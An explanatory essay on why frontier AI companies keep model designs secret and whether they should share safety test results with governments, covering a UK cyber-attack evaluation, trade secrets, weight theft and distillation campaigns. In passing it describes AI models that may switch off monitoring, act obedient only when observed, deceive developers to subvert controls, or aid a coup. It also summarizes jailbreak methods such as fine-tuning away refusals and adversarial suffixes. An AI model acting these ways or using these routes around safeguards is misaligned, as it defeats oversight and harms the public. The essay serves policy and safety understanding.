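# Secrecy of frontier AI model designs and whether companies should have to share safety test results with governments

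## What companies keep private and what a safety test result is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build these models and publish little about how they do it. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They largely decide for themselves how much of the results to share with outsiders. Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to require some disclosure, but whether companies should have to give governments the test results themselves is still disputed.

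The dispute mixes two kinds of secrecy, about how a company built a model and about what the model can do. A good reason for hiding the design is not necessarily a good reason for hiding the test results, and much of the argument is about how far a company can share the results without revealing the design.

### What a model consists of

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with what the user types. The program's design, called the architecture, specifies how many layers of calculation it has, how large they are and how they connect. Most frontier models use a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so companies keep their own variations and the sizes they chose private.

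Training sets the model's weights. The developer starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, feeds the model text (the training data), has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the numbers a little each time to improve the predictions. Later stages use examples of good answers, and rewards for solving problems or behaving as the developer wants. The training method includes the choice of data and its order, the rewards, and the settings. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training. It is a rough measure of a model's scale, so legislators use it to decide whom a law covers. The threshold in California's law is 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff.

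Someone who uses a finished model through a website sees the inputs and outputs, the price, the speed and whatever the company publishes. The weights stay on the company's servers. Users can infer only a little about the rest. A fast and cheap model is probably small, and a model that recites a long passage word for word was probably trained on it. Even the output may be incomplete, since several developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data and training method, and other companies have since followed its example to varying degrees.

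Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The architecture is also public, because nobody can run the model without knowing it. The developer can still keep the training data and method private.

### One test, from threat to decision

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models and studies ways to reduce their risks. The Cabinet Office took it over in a reorganisation announced in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). UK AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview shows most of what goes into a safety test result.

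A safety test starts from a particular threat. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. The three threats it found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. UK AISI's test concerned cyberattacks. The worry is that a person without the skill or staff to attack a company's network could direct a model to do it.

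Testers then need tasks that stand in for the threat. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute describes two kinds of task. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

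How the testers set the model up matters as much as the tasks. UK AISI's testers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A more restrictive set-up would have produced a falsely reassuring score, because a real attacker would not hold the model back. Even the 100-million-token limit was probably too low to show the model's full ability. The model was still making progress when the tokens ran out, and the institute expects that a higher limit would raise the score. METR calls drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and found a commitment to it in only seven of the twelve policies.

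The score is the number of steps a model completes out of 32. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the network in three of ten attempts; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That increase alone could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is harder to attribute to chance because no model had finished it before.

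A score also needs to be reported with the conditions of the test. UK AISI's network had no defenders watching it and none of the usual defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but declines to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Someone who received only the figure "three in ten" might assume it applied to both.

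UK AISI's published account includes no pass mark and no verdict on release. The developer decides both. It compares such findings with a threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will take some action. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain thresholds. OpenAI's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two. A model reaches "High" if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if they create a new route with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI commits not to release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

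A company has to use judgement to decide whether a test score crosses a threshold. It cannot calculate, for example, whether completing 22 of 32 steps meets a threshold worded as "significantly increases". Some companies, including xAI, use numerical benchmarks to reduce the need for judgement, while Microsoft prefers thresholds in words because it considers the science too young for anything stricter. In either case, an outsider who is told only that a model "did not reach High" learns the company's judgement but not the evidence for it.

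### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The Last Ones measures capability, meaning what a model can do when someone competent pushes it. The testers asked Mythos Preview to attack a network, so the result doesn't show whether it would do so unasked.

In a test of behaviour, a tester might give the model an ordinary office task, leave it an opportunity to switch off the software that monitors it, and watch what it does. METR found that some companies, but not all, test whether a model appears obedient under observation while pursuing other aims in secret. A weakness of these tests is that a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

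Safeguard tests measure the protections a developer has added to a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filters that block dangerous answers. The tester tries to get past these protections, as a determined user would.

A government needs different versions of a model to test its abilities and its safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to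 its parent institute, NIST, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so that refusals don't hide the abilities the testers want to measure. But a version without safeguards can't show how well they work. If a company relies on safeguards to justify releasing a highly capable model, only tests of the public version can check whether they are good enough.

A test result also differs from an incident report, which is a notice that a model has caused harm or nearly caused it. Kodama and Chen give an example where the two are very close. California's law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls. But if the model does this in a test designed to bring out deception, it counts as a test result, and the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

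### Five levels of disclosure

"Sharing test results" can mean anything from a paragraph to the keys of the building. It helps to separate five levels.

1. A published summary gives the conclusion and some headline figures, such as the three successes in ten. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models to report tests and safeguards, sit here or somewhat higher.

2. Full results cover every attempt at every task, failures included. For The Last Ones that would mean the step at which each of the ten attempts ended and how many tokens it had used by then. UK AISI's charts go part of the way, with the average and the range from worst attempt to best.

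3. Methods and raw logs add the exact instructions, the tools, the scoring rules and a record of everything the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press a homely example of why this matters: a check that an AI agent has booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake that it made on the way. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of Cooling Tower, before it could show whether it was any good at attacking industrial equipment. Only a record of the steps can reveal that sort of thing. A log of a successful attack is also a set of instructions for one, so this level is a poor candidate for publication.

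4. Access to the model lets the recipient run tests of its own. CAISI's agreements work at this level, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen.

5. Design details are the architecture, the training data, the training method and the compute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, lists training data among the documents that an evaluator may need.

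A higher level doesn't always include everything the lower ones provide. A government with access to a model can check a company's figures itself, which it can't do from the company's logs, but it may not know how the company produced them. A government can get access to an open-weight model without asking the company. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights online, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

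### Who receives the results

The widest audience is the public. Anyone can then criticise the test, and the readers include rival companies and would-be attackers.

A company can open its model to an independent evaluator, a private or nonprofit organization that tests it under an agreement. The European code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, with enough computing power and staff for the tests. Outside such rules, the evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit evaluators' access and go without their evaluations.

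A company can also inform a government in confidence. Officials may know things about weapons and hostile states that neither the company nor a private evaluator knows, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings with experts from across the government. The drawback is that nobody else may learn anything. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared.

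A developer can share different amounts of information with different recipients. It can give CAISI a model stripped of its safeguards and give the public three sentences. Any legal duty to share has to specify how much companies must share and with whom, and two people who agree that companies "should share their results" may have quite different laws in mind.

### What a model can do and how a company built it

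UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview reports the tasks, number of attempts, token budgets, scores and caveats, but not the model's architecture, number of weights, training data or training method. Readers learn a good deal about what the model can do to a network without learning how to build another one. Most capability tests can keep a model's design private in this way, because the tester needs the model's answers and actions, which are available through the same interface that any customer uses.

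Some safety questions can only be investigated with material that a competitor would also like to have. The European code also expects that evaluators may need to see a model's chain of thought, its logits (the scores it assigns to each possible next token) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), so far as the model's security allows. A tester who suspects that a model behaves well only because it has detected the test would want to read its reasoning. A tester who suspects that the test questions were in the training data would want to search that data.

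## Commercial reasons for keeping model designs private

AI laboratories used to publish much of what they now keep private. Google's researchers described the transformer in a 2017 conference paper, and a year later the company released BERT, a language model based on the transformer, along with its weights. Publishing helped laboratories hire researchers who cared about their academic reputations, and it did little commercial harm while hardly anyone was selling language models.

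OpenAI moved away from this practice in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's design was public throughout this period, while OpenAI held back the weights. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access to the model, but still published the model's size, the mix of training data and the compute in its paper.

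OpenAI disclosed less about its model's design in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) than it had before. It said that GPT-4 was a transformer, that the training data were partly public and partly licensed, and that human feedback had shaped the answers. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the compute, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI also hid the amount of compute in its charts. It had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and it plotted the results on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers can't tell how much was used. The report still includes exam scores, known weaknesses and a long account of risks.

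Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He again put competition first in an interview with The Verge, quoted at the time by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and added that GPT-4 had not been easy to develop. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to favour open release in its early years, and predicted that the danger would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

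The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relayed the story. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed researchers' claims that the company had also held back work showing its own models performing worse than others. Rivals couldn't use those results to build anything, but Google's customers might want to know about them.

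### Costly to find, cheap to copy

A developer looking for a better training method tries many changes, such as a new mix of data or a different schedule for adjusting the weights. Most don't help. Some help a small model but fail on a large one, so the developer has to repeat promising tests at increasing scale, and each test occupies expensive chips for days or weeks. The change that works may be tiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the industry's secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. A rival who learns of the change avoids the cost of finding it and only has to write the code and check that it works.

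In its December 2024 paper on its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price for the chips. The company stated that this figure excluded all earlier research and experiments. A competitor that copies the design avoids much of the cost of that earlier work.

Sometimes a rival gains a lot merely from learning that an approach works, and a company reveals this when it sells a product that uses the approach. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method private. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought, listing competitive advantage among its reasons. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a similar reasoning model, along with an account of its training.

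The value of a secret to its owner comes down to a simple product:

value of secrecy = extra profit per month of lead × months of lead that secrecy adds

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $500 million to find an improvement that brings in an extra $200 million a month until a rival has it. If the company publishes the method, rivals adopt it within two months. If the company keeps it secret, they need six months to find it on their own. Secrecy therefore adds four months of lead, worth $800 million. It also makes the research profitable, because six months of lead bring in $1.2 billion. Two months bring in only $400 million, which is less than the research cost, so a company that had to publish would do better to leave the work to someone else. If an employee leaves and a rival has the method after three months, secrecy adds only one month of lead, worth $200 million.

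Secrecy also has commercial drawbacks. If every company hides its failures, each pays for the same failed experiments, and all of them might progress faster if they all published. But a company that published alone would help its rivals and get nothing in return. Secrecy can also drive away researchers. According to the data firm Zeki, cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's analysts think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have contributed to the fall. Current and former staff mentioned money, low morale and shares in rival companies, so the rules are at most one cause among several.

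The formula also has to be applied to each piece of information separately. For instance, to justify hiding its test scores, a company would have to say how many months a rival would gain by learning that a model completed 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack.

### Trade secrets and patents

Companies can legally protect this knowledge as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The definition covers formulas, methods, processes and code, so it includes training recipes. A record of what failed can also qualify, since it would save a competitor money.

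What counts as reasonable protection for a trade secret depends on the circumstances. A company will usually have staff sign confidentiality agreements, limit who can open which files, and log who does. The requirement to take reasonable precautions pushes companies towards silence even about minor details, because carelessness can weaken a later claim in court.

If a company describes its method in a paper, it permanently loses trade secret protection for that method, and anyone may use it. The company can still share a secret with employees, suppliers of computing power and outside evaluators without losing protection, provided they have a duty to keep it. A confidential report to a government could work the same way, although opponents of a reporting requirement point out that trade secrets also have constitutional protection as property.

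The act forbids theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but it expressly allows rivals to discover the same secret independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. An owner who loses a secret in either way has no claim against anyone.

Unlike trade secret protection, a patent binds even someone who makes the same invention independently. But the applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application eighteen months after filing. The patent lasts twenty years from filing, but keeping the method secret might have given the company a lead of only a few months. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because a rival trains its model on its own servers and the finished model may carry no visible trace of the method. A US patent generally doesn't cover training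 in another country. American courts also don't allow patents on abstract ideas, a rule that excludes a good deal of mathematics and software. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court threw out patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data, though a real improvement to the learning method might still qualify.

Google has held a US patent on the transformer since 2019. Its competitors built their businesses on transformers anyway, and Google is not publicly known to have sued any of them over the patent.

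### Training data and the risk of being sued

Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about their training data, since a published list of sources can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

In February 2023, Meta's researchers published a paper on their model LLaMA that named its training datasets, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors sued Meta that July and cited the paper in their complaint. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, the same month, with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The dates don't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but the second paper gave potential plaintiffs less to cite.

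Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that this did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. The company's legal exposure therefore came from where it got its data, which is the question AI companies are least willing to answer.

Publishing training data carries risks beyond copyright claims. LAION-5B was a public list of billions of images and captions that several developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found that it contained links to child sexual abuse material, and the organisation behind it took it down. The researchers could check the dataset because it was public, whereas a company with an equally flawed private dataset would not have faced that scrutiny.

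The wish to hide copying deserves less sympathy than the wish to profit from one's own research. A company that spent $100 million on a discovery has a fair claim to some benefit from it, but it is much harder to see why it should be entitled to hide from an author that it copied her book. Both motives often give a company reason to withhold the same document, so an outsider who is refused a list of data sources can't tell which one explains the refusal.

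### What companies actually disclose

The most systematic record of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data, compute and training methods), 30 concern the model itself and its testing, and 36 concern its use after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports from public sources for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute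 their scores.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published on the project's own website, gave IBM a score of 95 and ranked xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models, averaging 9 of the 34 points available in that area. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got three or fewer. Only one of the 34 facts was public for most companies, which was whose computers they had used. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

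The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between the two editions: 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and several became stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored well below the average. Companies' behavior is better evidence of a real retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies willing to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%.

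Commercial incentives only partly explain which companies are open about their models. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it is not competing to build the most capable model, so it gains more from openness and risks less. Suppliers to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models. But Midjourney and the French company Mistral scored zero on this measure, and neither leads the field in general-purpose models, which suggests that a company can be secretive without having a large lead to protect.

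Secrecy about training data is a particular problem for safety tests because it makes published results harder to interpret. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

### How long the secrets last

Keeping a design secret has little commercial value if rivals will catch up quickly anyway. The time it takes for open-weight models, which anyone can download, to gain abilities that only closed models had is a rough measure of how quickly that happens.

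Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each day from January to late May 2026. It used an index that combines many benchmarks and defined the lag as the time since the best model of any kind had been no better than the open one. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in its previous estimate, which covered 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

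Open-weight models may be more than six months behind the leading companies' models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

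These figures measure the whole lead over open-weight developers, and secrecy is only one source of it. Closed developers also have more chips, more money and experienced staff. If a closed developer would have kept two months of its four-month lead after publishing everything, secrecy added the other two. The lag is therefore better read as an upper limit on what secrecy adds than as an estimate of it. The lag also doesn't show that any secret got out, because Z.ai may have reached the same score by a different route or through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a closed one. A company whose method is still private can then keep its lower costs after it has lost its lead in ability.

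Some design details stay hidden for years. Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three years after OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute, the table has only an outside estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

A lead of a few months can also be worth a great deal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, which is more than $5 billion a month. If a tenth of that depended on being ahead (a hypothetical share), each month of lead would bring in over $500 million. The same article describes the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks behind that revenue, so the share at risk may be growing.

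Competitors that also keep their models closed can still catch up by hiring each other's staff. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki data that Nolan reported. In June OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Google's Gemini models and co-invented the transformer. Such people may not take any files with them, and they still owe their old employer confidentiality. But they can't forget which experiments failed, and a new employer benefits when they don't repeat them. California, where many of these companies are based, also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

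The hiring figures show that knowledge can move between companies when employees change jobs, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much does. The figures also suggest that secrecy is least effective against rich competitors who can afford to hire those employees, and most effective against universities, small companies and others who depend on published papers.

DeepSeek's papers are a counterexample to the commercial argument for secrecy. The company described the architecture of V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and much of its training method. It also gave away the weights, and became famous for this openness. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba have also published detailed technical reports. So a company can reveal much of its design and still compete. Even these companies withhold some information, especially their training data, and DeepSeek scored only 32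 on the transparency index.

All three were also behind the leaders when they published. A company that is behind has little lead to lose, and it can attract users and recruits by being open. Meta's record is consistent with this. It released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026 and which scored close to the best closed models on Epoch AI's index.

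## Security reasons for secrecy, and the case for openness

When OpenAI withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited safety as well as competition. The safety argument is that criminals, terrorists or a hostile government could use what AI companies know. The strength of this argument depends on what a company keeps secret, because weights, training methods, bulk outputs and details of safeguards each help an adversary in a different way.

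### What an adversary could do with each

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying for the research and training, and needs only enough chips. The developer can't ban the thief's account or see what they ask. Filters that check questions and answers usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy. The stolen model will still refuse some dangerous requests, but the thief can train the refusals away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to an open-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

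Training methods are less useful to a criminal than stolen weights, because the criminal would still need thousands of chips and a team of engineers to use them. A government or large company that already has both could use the methods to build a model as good as the original and keep improving it, whereas stolen weights go out of date as better models appear.

An adversary can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, without breaking into anything, if it can collect enough of the model's answers.

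Knowing how a safeguard works helps people get past it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. AI safeguards don't meet that standard, because they have no key and nobody can prove that a filter will catch every wording of a dangerous question. Hiding the details therefore gives some protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If it had known how the safeguard worked, it could have skipped most of those requests, and Anthropic would have had less chance to notice the attempt.

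### Theft of weights and methods

The usual scale for how well a company protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker the company could probably stop |
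|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | The leading hacking states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same states, when the company is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 routes of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security company. They range from ordinary hacking to bribing staff, so a company can't reach the higher security levels just by buying better software.

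Companies say little about where they stand on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted its own "ASL-3" security standard, which aims to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. The standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that single the company out. That puts it below SL4, and arguably below SL3, which covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models of a given ability, but not to report how well Google protects its own. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or working on SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4.

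If that guess is right, a determined government could probably steal the weights of most frontier models. This matters for the security argument because a company that withholds its design from the public and its own regulators could still lose it to a foreign intelligence agency.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If a company limited outgoing traffic from its secure servers to one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost eight days to copy them, and the company might notice. A training insight, however, can be a few lines of code. According to a follow-up RAND report, such insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The report extends the five levels to these insights and concludes that companies can still reduce the risk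 substantially with practical measures, many of which the leading developers may already use.

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company is probably the one for which Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was prosecuted. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the 2025 indictment as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine for training models, so the case concerned the means of building models rather than the weights of any particular one.

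While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for a Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his own company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In September Chhabria sentenced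 him to a year in prison, minus a day. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

The case is good evidence that an employee with ordinary access can steal valuable designs. It is weaker evidence of state espionage, though the US government is still pursuing the matter. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

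### Distillation by Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

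By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost 3 million a day, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed another 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The periods overlap, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

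Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's chain of thought, its written reasoning. A student model can learn from this reasoning how to solve a problem, whereas the final answer may show it only the solution. Developers that hide the reasoning from users therefore have a security reason as well as a commercial one.

According to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from it. In the company's experiments, distillation improved dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject. If this holds generally, a developer can't prevent this by filtering out dangerous answers, because a student model that learns to reason better can apply that reasoning to weapons too.

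Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3, saying it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

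The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, in its September report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

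Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees. The company objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment details and breach of its terms of service. It says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders largely cannot verify its counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

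Chinese developers probably collected American models' outputs on a large scale. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their own models, according to Just Security. It is far less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from this, because the number of exchanges doesn't show what a model learned from them.

Anthropic says that new defences have since cut the extraction by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The defences include automatic detection, account bans and stricter usage limits. None of them depends on hiding Claude's architecture or its test scores, because a distiller can work through an account without knowing either.

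### The costs of secrecy

Outside researchers find flaws that developers miss, and some of their methods only work if they can see inside a model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to generate strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, whose developers had not found the problem. Researchers and attackers alike need open weights to produce the strings this way. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing.

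Secrecy can also hide poor work. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. That decision may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company could question it for more than a year. Outsiders would be equally unable to question a company that cited security to withhold information that was merely embarrassing.

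A third objection is that if only a handful of companies know what the best models can do, their leaders could use those capabilities to gain power before anyone else knows they exist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to take over a country. They want companies to disclose their models' capabilities, but they also want strong security, since someone could steal a model or tamper with it for the same purpose. Companies can do both by reporting what a model can do while protecting the model itself.

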